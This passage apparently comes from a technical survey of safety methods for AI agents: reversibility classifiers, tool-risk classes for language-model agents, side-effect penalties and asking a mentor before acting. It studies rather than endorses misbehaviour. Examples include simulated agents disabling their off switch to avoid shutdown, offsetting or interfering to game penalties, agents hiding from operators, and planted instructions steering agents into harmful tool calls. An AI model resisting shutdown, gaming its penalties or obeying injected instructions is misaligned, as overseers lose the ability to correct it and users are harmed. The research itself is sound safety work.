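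The method also uses only pairs of events that are close together in time. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them, Ferret shows a position where one push takes 17 actions to reverse. If the time window is shorter than that, the data can't show that the push is reversible. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the fixed window and the use of one threshold for all situations. It estimates reversibility from how often the agent has returned within K steps, and combines this with a rollback. Someone still has to choose K, and a robot that never puts the box back would still get a score of zero.

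An agent can use the classifier in two ways. It can subtract a penalty from the reward for actions that seem irreversible, much as relative reachability penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. Or a filter can reject such actions and make the agent choose again. The penalty is sometimes better than the filter, as in Sokoban, where about half the levels can't be solved without an irreversible push, for instance because a target is next to a wall. The agent with the penalty solved almost all the levels and got stuck less often than one without it.

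The filter works better when every irreversible action is bad. In a task where a moving cart balances a pole, a filter with a suitable threshold let even a random policy reach the maximum of 50,000 steps, while standard learning agents typically lasted less than 3,000. Ferret writes that the filter can guarantee safety "from the very first step", but this means the first step after the classifier has been trained. That training has to include falling poles for the classifier to learn which movements make them fall.

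Only about 1% of actions in Sokoban are irreversible, so a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right about 99% of the time. Suppose a more useful classifier errs on 5% of each kind of action. Among 10,000 actions, it will catch 95 of the 100 irreversible ones, miss 5, and raise 495 false alarms. If a designer raises the alarm threshold to reduce the false alarms, the classifier will miss more irreversible actions.

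### The first time

All these estimates need experience to improve, which is a serious weakness if the first mistake can't be undone. Eysenbach and colleagues concede that their agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. In a laboratory, this means that someone has to pick up the robot's puck. If an agent has to learn the same way that it shouldn't delete a company's only customer database, the database will be gone before the agent learns to avoid deleting it.

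An agent can confirm that an action is reversible by taking it and then undoing it, but if the action is irreversible, the test itself causes the harm. An agent can therefore gather plenty of training data on irreversible actions with mild consequences but almost none on ruinous ones.

Similarity to past actions helps to some extent. A robot that has broken ten cups will probably be careful with plates. But suppose an agent has learned that deleting files is irreversible, then replaces an encryption key. This looks like a routine settings change and deletes nothing, but if nobody kept the old key, every backup encrypted with it is now unreadable. In Heaven or Hell, where the two doors look identical, experience with other doors doesn't help at all.

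Moldovan and Abbeel's rover partly avoids the problem because it can learn about a slope without driving on it. A simulator can also provide harmless examples. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) lets researchers adjust how irreversible a simulated environment is and check whether a state is recoverable. Nobody can run such a check on a live company, so agents working in one need information about irreversible actions before they take them.

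### Sorting tool calls in advance

People can write some of this information down for language-model agents, because these agents usually act through named tools. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes according to what it would take to recover from a successful call. The tools were on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to other software.

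| Class | Recovery | Example | Tools | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing to undo | Read from a database | 333 | Act |
| R1 | Exact restoration | Commit a change in Git | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2 | An acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Create a database table | 18 | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Reset Git's list of changes to commit | 39 | Ask every time |
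| R4 | None | Write to a database | 115 | Never act alone |

Rules can assign a lower class to particular uses of a tool, but only if they match a narrow form known to be harmless. A rule that matches every database command beginning with SELECT would be too broad, because such commands normally only read data but can call a function that changes something. An unknown tool with no trusted description is classed as R4, so the agent has to ask before using it for the first time. This is a sensible answer to the problem of the first mistake, although it means people are interrupted more often.

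Nobody knows how accurate the classes are, because no independent set of correct answers exists. Sufi reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry for 75, were higher for 67 and lower for 6. If he was right, the registry underestimates irreversibility much more often than it overestimates it. But he approved 139 of the ratings in batches from an AI system's suggestions. At least one suggestion was wrong, because it classed a browser search tool as harmless although the tool can write its results to a file.

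Many tools also come with hints from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to assign 481 tools to their own classes. The assigned class matched the registry's for 363 tools, was stricter for 85 and was more lenient for 33. If we take the registry as correct, an agent that relied on the hints would ask for approval unnecessarily for 41 tools and fail to ask when it should for 20, 14 of which the registry lists as irreversible.

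Waghmare and Sufi then applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model. In 29 runs, planted instructions had led the agent to do something harmful that the researchers could trace to a particular action. Their guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have asked before 18. The guard would have flagged the other 11 because it treats a web request as a possible leak once the agent has read private data, since the request itself can carry data out.

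In the 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have made 1,904 requests, only nine more than the simpler rule. That is still about 1.6 requests per run, and only 119 of the 770 runs in which the agent succeeded would have had none. A rule covering only severe actions would have made 1,087 requests in the harmless runs, but caught 9 of the 29 harmful actions.

### The same command in different systems

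The same command can meet Waghmare and Sufi's requirements for exact restoration in one system and fail them in another. They demonstrate this by closing a browser tab that contains unsaved text. In their tests, reopening the tab restored the text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. None of the three browsers restored any text from an editor with formatting, but all three restored the text exactly if the page had saved every keystroke locally. An estimator trained only on Firefox and plain text boxes would learn that closing a tab is reversible.

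Git, which programmers use to track versions, has a command that undoes the latest commit. It normally works. But if the agent made its commit during a merge, which combines two lines of work, the command restores the files without restoring the record that a merge was under way. And if a colleague has since made another commit, the command removes the colleague's commit from the branch instead of the agent's.

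Databases also differ in when they make a change final. Some wait for confirmation and can cancel the change until then. The SQLite tool that Waghmare and Sufi tested made each change final before reporting back, so cancelling it afterwards had no effect. The agent could still restore the old value if it had saved a copy and nobody had changed the same row in the meantime.

A class attached to a tool's name can't capture all of this. For example, the registry classifies a Git commit as R1, which is wrong during a merge if the agent relies on the documented undo command. A monitor would have to check for a merge in progress and for later commits every time.

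### Deriving the way back before approval

*POLAR* presents a program that checks whether an action can be undone before each tool call that would change something. For every tool, a person writes down which other tools could undo it and under what conditions. The program searches these entries for a sequence of calls that would reverse the proposed action, and checks the conditions against the current database. When it refuses an action, it can therefore give a specific reason, such as a missing undo step.

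Each step in the sequence gets a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse keeps the full weight that the person gave it. A compensating action loses part of its weight for whatever it can't restore, such as a cancellation fee. An action that uses something up for good or has effects outside the system scores 0. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. A sequence with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.855 passes with 0.855, but adding a step that scores 0 would block it. Small losses don't add up under this rule, so ten cancellations that each incur the same fee score the same as one.

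The test simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six language models and 150 attempted runs for each combination of model and company. The average reward, which measures success at the task, rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations. For the airline, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 with four of the models. For the shop, it fell from 0.455 to 0.213 with gpt-oss-120B, one of the larger models. The actions the program most often blocked in the shop were returns and exchanges, which it counted as effects outside the system, although they can be what a customer wants.

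Even the gains for the airline may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with one model, the researchers removed all the airline's undo entries, which made the program refuse nearly every change. The reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. The difference is well within the margin of error, so a program that almost always refuses may do as well.

The program blocked 1,745 calls, but nobody labelled which of them would have done harm, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. It may also approve an irreversible call if the person who writes the entries records how to undo a tool's action but forgets one of its irreversible effects. The program can't discover the omission because it doesn't try out the undo sequence or simulate the state after the action. A missing entry is therefore as dangerous for this program as missing experience is for a learned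 estimate.

### When "recoverable" means something else

A training method called RAIL (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026, *Optimizing What Policies Learn From*) also learns to estimate "recoverability", but in a different sense. RAIL builds on a common way to train language models, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and learns from the differences in their rewards. The model learns nothing if all the attempts fail or all succeed. RAIL looks for points in a task where additional or more varied attempts would make the rewards differ more, and defines recoverability as the expected increase in the variance of the rewards.

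Suppose eight attempts from some point all fail, so the variance in outcomes is 0. If more varied attempts would succeed half the time, the variance would rise to 0.25 and the point would count as recoverable. If instead all eight attempts succeed and further ones would too, the variance stays at 0 and the point counts as unrecoverable, although nothing has gone wrong.

RAIL first collects examples using a simple rule, which is to make extra attempts when the model is uncertain what to do next. A controller learns from the results and then takes over deciding when to make extra attempts. It gives more weight to recent results because the model keeps changing during training. On the operating-system and database tasks of AgentBench, a set of tests for language-model agents, RAIL had the highest success rates of the methods compared, with a similar number of attempts or fewer.

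These results are evidence that a system can learn where extra practice is useful, but they don't measure how accurately it can recognise an action it can't undo. An error in RAIL's estimate mostly wastes computing time, since the tasks are meant to be repeated. The score also excludes any damage that the reward doesn't measure. For example, if the reward for a database task depends only on a correct answer, an agent that answers correctly but deletes an unrelated table still gets the full reward.

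## Can penalising side effects keep correction possible?

A designer who can't list every irreversible action can lower an agent's reward whenever the agent changes what it could still achieve later. Researchers call this kind of penalty an impact measure. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) explains its purpose using a game of several rounds. In each round, the designers write a reward function, the agent maximises it, and the designers then correct their mistakes. If a factory robot breaks an expensive machine in the first round, a better reward function in the second won't repair the machine. Nobody knows the correct reward function in advance, but an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one.

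An impact measure changes the reward that the agent learns from, so it works only if the agent maximises that reward, but a fallback guarantee has to hold however bad the agent's recommendations are. A designer can make an impact measure more like a wrapper by computing the penalty outside the agent and using it to choose among the agent's proposals.

### A box in the corner

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split the design of an impact measure into two choices. The designer chooses a baseline, which is the state to compare the agent's actual state with, and a way to measure the deviation between the two. At each step the agent receives

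r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, d is the deviation and β is the weight of the penalty.

As in Sokoban, a penalty still allows irreversible actions that the task requires. With a suitable β, the reward for making an omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but saving a few seconds by walking through a vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

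The simplest measure of deviation is unreachability, which is 1 if the agent can no longer get back to the baseline state and 0 if it can, so it is 1 whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. The following room shows why this matters. The agent (A) has to reach the goal (G), and it can push the box (X) but not pull it.

```
# # # # # #
# . A # # #
# . X . . #
# # . . . #
# # # . G #
# # # # # #
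```

The shortest route takes five moves and starts by pushing the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. A seven-move route goes around to the left and pushes the box to the right. The agent can push the box back later but ends up on the other side of it, so neither route lets the agent restore the starting state. Unreachability is therefore 1 for both routes, so penalising it gives the agent no reason to take the longer one.

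Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, is the average loss of access to all states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum covers every state x in the set of states S. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 otherwise. In a discounted version, R(s; x) is smaller for states that take longer to reach.

At the start, the agent can reach 60 different combinations of its own position and the box's. After it pushes the box to the right, it can still reach 47 of them, so the deviation is 13/60 = 0.22. After it pushes the box into the corner, it can reach only 10, and the deviation is 50/60 = 0.83. If the goal is worth 50 and each move costs 1, as in Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the short route earns 45 and the long one 43 without a penalty. With a β of 10, applied once when the agent pushes the box, the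 totals are 36.7 and 40.8, and the long route wins. (This leaves out the options that the agent loses when the run ends.)

Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues developed from this idea, counts goals instead of states. The designer picks some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is the most that the agent could earn from goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent's reward R(s, a) becomes

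R(s, a) − λ · Σ|Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

Suppose there are five auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Pushing the box to the right reduces the value of one goal to zero, and pushing it into the corner reduces four to zero. With a λ of 0.67, the penalties are 0.67 × 10/50 = 0.13 and 0.67 × 40/50 = 0.54.

This formula penalises gains as well as losses. An agent that expects a shutdown could achieve much more by hiding from its operators, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage that. The drawback is that the agent also has less reason to make improvements nobody asked for.

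### Sushi, vases and the choice of baseline

The box moves only if the agent pushes it. In an environment that changes on its own, the choice of baseline matters much more, and the obvious baselines give the agent bad incentives.

Suppose the side-effect penalty is based on comparing the current state with the starting state. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulations, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. This makes every state with uneaten sushi unreachable. The agent's task has nothing to do with the sushi, but the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference.

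The designer could instead compare the current state with the one that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent has no reason to take it. But suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent's task is to rescue it. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the run. The agent can collect its reward for the rescue and then put the vase back on the belt to stop the penalty, a behaviour called offsetting.

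Turner and colleagues address this with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and putting the vase back does not reduce that penalty.

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures with simple learning agents that trained for 10,000 runs. Scores were scaled so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. With the starting-state baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 on the sushi task, compared with 0.8 for an agent with no penalty. With the inaction baseline, discounted relative reachability scored 0 on the vase task, compared with 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. A badly chosen baseline can therefore cause harm that an agent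 with no penalty would mostly have avoided. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well on the box, sushi and vase tasks. Unreachability scored 0 on the box task with every baseline.

These scores are somewhat inflated, because Krakovna and colleagues chose each β using the true score, which the agent couldn't see. A designer who could measure the true score in real use would have little need for an impact measure.

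Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison on five small tasks, using 30 random auxiliary goals. The agent had to avoid wedging a box in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, putting a rescued vase back on the belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. Their full method passed all five, but most changes to it led to a failure. The agent blocked the pallet and disabled the switch with the starting-state baseline, put the vase back with the inaction baseline, and disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses. Relative reachability in its original form failed on the switch and the vase, but Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five if it used their baseline and also penalised gains. The experiment is therefore better evidence for their choice of baseline and for penalising gains than for counting goals instead of states.

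Five random goals were enough on the box task. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal is correlated with its ability to achieve many others.

### Harm that comes later

The stepwise baseline has a serious gap because it can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on the belt, and the vase breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is intact, just as it would be if the agent had kept hold of it. When the vase breaks, the baseline compares this outcome with doing nothing at that last step, when the vase would have broken anyway. The deviation is therefore zero at every step, although the agent caused the damage.

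Inaction rollouts close this gap by simulating the future. A model predicts what would follow from the actual state if the agent did nothing from then on, and does the same for the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues compare the two futures using a weighted average of the value at each step:

(1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

Here V_k could be the agent's ability to reach a state with an intact vase after k steps, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If γ is 0.9 and the vase breaks after two steps, the weighted average is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. If the agent never puts the vase on the belt, the average is 1. The difference of 0.81 counts against the agent immediately, before the vase breaks.

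The penalty shrinks the longer the harm is delayed. If the vase breaks after 50 steps instead of two, the difference is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, so the agent can almost ignore it. Raising γ to 0.99 increases this to 0.61, but the model then has to predict much further ahead. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later step, nine steps ahead in their tests. This is simpler but misses harm that comes after that step.

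A rollout can greatly change the measured effect of disabling an off switch. Suppose the agent has two steps in which to disable the switch before it gets shut down, and the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step that the agent stays on. With a γ of 0.996, this goal has a value of 250 if the agent disables the switch at once. If it waits one step, the value is still 249, a difference of only 1, because the calculation assumes that it will disable the switch at the next step. With a rollout in which the agent does nothing in both steps, the shutdown goes ahead and the difference is about 250. In Turner and colleagues' test, a version of their agent without rollouts disabled the switch.

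Rollouts require a model that predicts the delayed effects. The researchers had perfect models of their small worlds, whereas a designer would have to build a model of a hospital or a company. The simulated agent also does nothing after its action, which can make ordinary behaviour look dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) give the example of a jump in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, where the rollout leaves out the landing even if the agent has a good plan for it.

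Even a perfect model doesn't solve every case. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent is penalised when it opens the door. One step later, doing nothing already leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty and the agent has no incentive to save the vase. If gains also count as deviations, closing the door leads to a second penalty, because it again changes what happens to the vase.

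### Paying an agent to keep later tasks possible

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 method returns to the inaction baseline, where the agent always has a reason to close the door, and tries to deal with offsetting in another way. It starts from the reason that side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else afterwards. The agent therefore gets a bonus for its ability to complete an unknown future task. In a world without chance events, the bonus is proportional to

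Σ F(i) · γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(s′))

where F(i) is the probability that the next task is to reach goal i. N_i(s) is the number of steps to that goal from the actual state, and N_i(s′) is the number from the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing since the start.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal is three steps away in the baseline state. If it is also three steps away in the actual state, it contributes its probability multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.73. The multiplier falls to 0.35 if the agent's actions have put the goal ten steps away, and to zero if they have made it unreachable, but it stays at 0.73 if they have brought the goal within one step. The agent can therefore never earn more from the bonus than it would by doing nothing, which removes the incentive to interfere. Once the customer has eaten the sushi in the baseline future, no task that involves the sushi counts, so the agent earns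 nothing by stealing it.

The proof covers only worlds without chance events. Suppose a visitor knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other 90%. To set the right incentive, the designer would have to know whether the visitor would have knocked over the vase in a given case, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to make that possible outside a simulator.

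The experiments counted unwanted effects per run. The first column below shows interference with the sushi, and the others show side effects. In the coin tasks, boxes stand in the agent's way and coins disappear when the agent collects them, so it can't complete these tasks without irreversible actions.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
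| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| For future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Too large to compute |
| Same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The second row shows a problem with systems that preserve only the ability to undo. Once the task requires one irreversible action, the agent loses the whole bonus, so nothing discourages further damage. The last row shows that approximation weakens the protection, since the network prevented only about two thirds of the side effects on the largest task.

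The inaction baseline also brings offsetting back. Krakovna and colleagues want to keep the useful kind, such as closing the door, and prevent the harmful kind by rewarding the agent for as long as the task's result lasts. An agent that earns a reward for every step in which the rescued vase is intact won't put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues consider offsetting unsolved and object that many tasks have no clear final result. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore other harm, and an agent that keeps earning rewards after it has finished has a reason to resist shutdown.

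### SafeLife

Exact versions of these measures are impractical in large environments. Relative reachability compares every pair of states, and a folder where each of 20 files can be present or absent has about a million states and a trillion pairs. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. It can disturb other patterns just by walking past, and the disturbance may spread for many steps.

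In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), attainable utility preservation worked with a single auxiliary goal. A neural network learned from random exploration to compress what it saw into one number, which served as the goal. The researchers measured side effects by how much the green cells, which the task reward ignores, differed from how they would have developed without the agent. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

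| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Similar |

A cruder penalty on every changed cell prevented more side effects than a penalty on lost options in two of the three tasks without random cells. But when new cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty wandered around and usually earned no reward. This is good evidence that measuring lost options works better than measuring change when the world is also changing for other reasons.

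The results are a limited guide to real use. Turner and colleagues tested the agents in the same environments the agents had trained in, and an agent could still do serious damage during training. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, although more goals had helped in the small gridworlds, and the researchers couldn't explain why. The penalty weight also had a narrow useful range. A final weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and larger weights stopped it from moving at all.

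### Language-model agents

Researchers have tested impact measures very little on language-model agents. The closest test comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, who borrow the form of attainable utility preservation. Several smaller models score each action that the main model could take, and also a cautious default action. The penalty is the sum of the differences between the two sets of scores. A controller raises the weight of the penalty after a violation and lowers it while things go well:

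λ_new = λ + η · (loss − α)

where α is the violation rate that the designer will tolerate and η sets the speed of adjustment.

In ten 100-step runs of a text-based adventure game, the main model's rate of avoidable ethical violations was 21.5% without the penalty. With the penalty, targets of 15%, 10% and 5% gave rates of 12.7%, 10.9% and 6.2%. The model's reward was 54.0 without the penalty, and 55.5, 49.0 and 39.5 at those targets. An agent that always chose the default action earned 35.0, so the strictest target removed most of the model's advantage over that agent.

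The test provides little evidence about irreversibility, because the smaller models judged qualities such as honesty and fairness, not which options an action would remove. The guarantee also covers only the long-run rate of violations, so a single permitted violation could delete the only customer database before the controller raises the weight. Overman and Bayati say that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, and they assume that the default action is always safe.

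Most other recent work measures side effects without penalising them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something unauthorised, such as changing the wrong item or writing to the wrong person. This also happened in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, so a test of task success alone would miss these errors. The rate was highest for ambiguous requests, at 38.8%.

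In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) train small models to take side effects into account, using declared effects instead of an impact measure. The models learn to ask for confirmation before they use a tool labelled "destructive". This habit carries over only partly to tools they hadn't seen in training.

Labels like these can miss lost options. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out that side-effect evaluations focus on calls that change data, although reading something can also permanently remove an option. For example, if an agent opens a link that works only once, the person who needed it can no longer use it. A measure based on attainable goals would in principle register that loss if one of the goals depended on the link.

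### Is doing nothing the right standard?

All these measures compare the agent's behaviour with some default, usually inaction, which can be disastrous if the agent is steering a car. Krakovna and colleagues identified a further problem with the example of a winding road, where the car would crash if the agent stopped steering at any point. The agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

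Researchers disagree about what the baseline is for. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues want it to represent what happens by default, good or bad, so that the agent doesn't count outcomes it hasn't caused. Lindner and colleagues want it to be a safe policy. Their view is the useful one for a fallback guarantee, because a crash does the same harm whether an action or a failure to act caused it. A designer who already has a trusted fallback, such as a controller that pulls over, could use it as the baseline. But finding such a fallback is much of the work, and Lindner and colleagues call safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

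Penalising side effects is also difficult in a chaotic world, where every action eventually changes almost everything. If an agent can predict that walking across a room will alter next month's weather, every step it might take will count as a large side effect, and it will prefer to stand still. Better predictions make this worse. The designer can describe the world more coarsely, or compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two exact futures. Lindner and colleagues favour the second idea but knew of no working version in 2021.

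### Useful work that can't be undone

Much useful work is irreversible, and the amount of change is a poor guide to whether it does harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. No penalty weight fixes this, because the plant shuts down if the weight is high and can still release the poison if it is low. The same penalty would discourage a controller from removing carbon dioxide from the air at no cost.

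Impact measures could give more weight to the options people care about. Relative reachability can weight some states more than others, and attainable utility preservation can use goals from the agent's intended work, such as handling vases or running the machines. This would probably help, but the designer would then have to specify what matters, which impact measures were meant to avoid. *Low impact agency* (2023) suggests that a language model could learn what people regard as high-impact from their ratings, but warns that the model may learn to exploit errors in the resulting check.

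### A penalty has a price

A large enough reward can outweigh any finite penalty. In Turner and colleagues' formula, an action that reduces every auxiliary goal to zero has a penalty of exactly λ. With their standard λ of 0.67, a reward of 1 outweighs that penalty. Their agents need the reward to be larger in order to finish the task, because finishing ends the run and removes every other option, and they never finished when λ was above 1.

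Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight, λ, and lowering it until the agent does useful work. Lindner and colleagues reply that the steps can skip the safe range. Suppose an agent does nothing when λ is above 1.2 and causes damage when it is below 1.1. A designer who tries 2, 1.5 and 1 will get two agents that do nothing and then one that causes damage. In a simulator this wastes some time, but on a live system the damage from the third trial may be irreversible.

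Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the trade-off with a ranking. Accepting human control, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth and avoiding impact all come before the task. To ensure that no task reward can justify a violation, the weight on impact must be more than 2B/c times the weight on the task, where the task reward lies between −B and B and c is the smallest impact that counts as a violation. If B is 1 and c is 0.1, the weight on impact must be more than 20 times as large. Nayebi also proves a limit on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned these values imperfectly. Both results are theorems, and the paper does not test them on language models.

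With the ranking, a large reward can no longer outweigh the penalty, but the other objections become more serious. If c is 0.001, the weight has to be more than 2,000 times as large. An agent that avoids even tiny impacts, however much its task suffers, may do nothing useful. The ranking also doesn't prevent any kind of harm that the measure leaves out.

Lindner and colleagues also suggest using an impact measure without fixing how much its penalty counts against the agent's reward. Instead, the agent could ask its designer before taking any action with a high penalty. The designer could then allow the omelette and forbid the poison, even though both are irreversible.

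## Does asking for help before acting restore the guarantee?

An agent that can ask for help before acting can learn that an action is catastrophic without taking it. In Heaven or Hell, a single question about the doors is enough. Several researchers have proved that a learner with this option can avoid traps while asking about a shrinking share of its actions. Their proofs assume that the mentor's answers stay equally good however many questions arrive, but people who approve AI agents' actions often click through the prompts.

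### Learning without seeing the risk

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that observes its situation at each step and then either acts or asks a mentor to choose the action. An action's payoff is the probability that it doesn't cause a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's probability minus the agent's. If the mentor would avoid catastrophe with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

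The agent never observes the payoffs. Similarly, a surgeon whose patient recovers after an operation with a 5% risk can't learn the size of that risk from the recovery. The agent can therefore learn only from the mentor's answers, and it needs some way to apply them to situations it hasn't asked about.

Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization, which means that what is safe in one situation is nearly safe in similar ones. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) is the payoff of action a there, then for any two situations

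|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The right-hand side is the distance between the situations times a constant L. Plaut and colleagues use spots on an X-ray as an example in their follow-up paper. Suppose L is 0.1 per millimetre. If an agent treats a 3.1 mm spot the way the doctor treated a 3 mm spot, the patient's chance of avoiding a catastrophe falls by at most 0.01.

If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption fails for a description that records only size. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would put the two spots far apart. They add that the agent needs neither this description nor L, only the distance to the nearest earlier question. The difficulty is then how to measure that distance. The commands that delete a test database and the live one may differ by one word, so an agent that compares the wording will treat them as nearly the same.

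### Too few questions

Even with local generalization, an agent that asks for help too rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would never cause. Plaut and colleagues prove that an algorithm's worst-case regret tends to 1 if the share of steps on which it asks shrinks to zero as the run gets longer.

In their construction, each situation is a random number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. They divide the range into equal sections and toss a coin for each section to decide which action is completely safe there. The other action is safe at the edges of the section but gets riskier towards the middle, as fast as L allows. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the completely safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about which action is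 completely safe in any other.

Suppose the run has a million steps, the agent asks 1,000 questions, and L is 1. The proof divides the run into about √(1,000 × 1,000,000) = 31,600 sections, so the agent asks nothing in at least 30,600 of them. In those sections it can only guess, and half its guesses are wrong, which adds up to about 484,000 wrong actions. Each wrong action has, on average, about a 1 in 126,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent has about a 2% chance of getting through the run without one, compared with 100% for the mentor.

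The number of sections matters. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask for help in nearly all of them. With a million, each wrong action would do so little harm that even an agent that was wrong at every step would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The result holds even if the agent knows L and every future situation in advance.

### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The construction defeats the agent because the mentor's policy follows no pattern. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. If the mentor operates whenever a risk score is above some threshold, the VC dimension is 1, because no threshold leads to an operation at the lower of two scores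 but not at the higher. In the construction with coin tosses, it equals the number of sections. (A class with a finite VC dimension is enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few points. If an adversary picks them, the proof uses a stricter measure, the Littlestone dimension.)

The algorithm keeps a weighted list of candidate policies. At randomly chosen steps, it asks the mentor what to do and lowers the weight of every policy that would have acted differently. At the other steps, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took the action this policy proposes. If that situation is close enough to the current one, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it asks the mentor.

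The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the familiarity check limits how much each mistake can add to the regret. The regret is at most the product of these two limits. For a run of T steps and situations with n dimensions, it is on the order of T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question is on the order of T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table gives the values for a million steps, with L set to 1 and the other constants and logarithms omitted.

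| Dimensions | Mistakes | Most that one mistake can cost | Regret | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 97% |

In one dimension, 10,000 well-spaced questions leave no situation further than 0.0001 from an answer. In ten dimensions, even a spacing of 0.1 would take around ten billion questions. The algorithm therefore has to treat any situation within 0.27 of an answer as familiar. A single mistake can then add 0.27 to the regret, and the agent must ask for help almost constantly to keep its mistakes to about two. Reducing the regret to 0.01 in ten dimensions would take a run of 10^42 steps.

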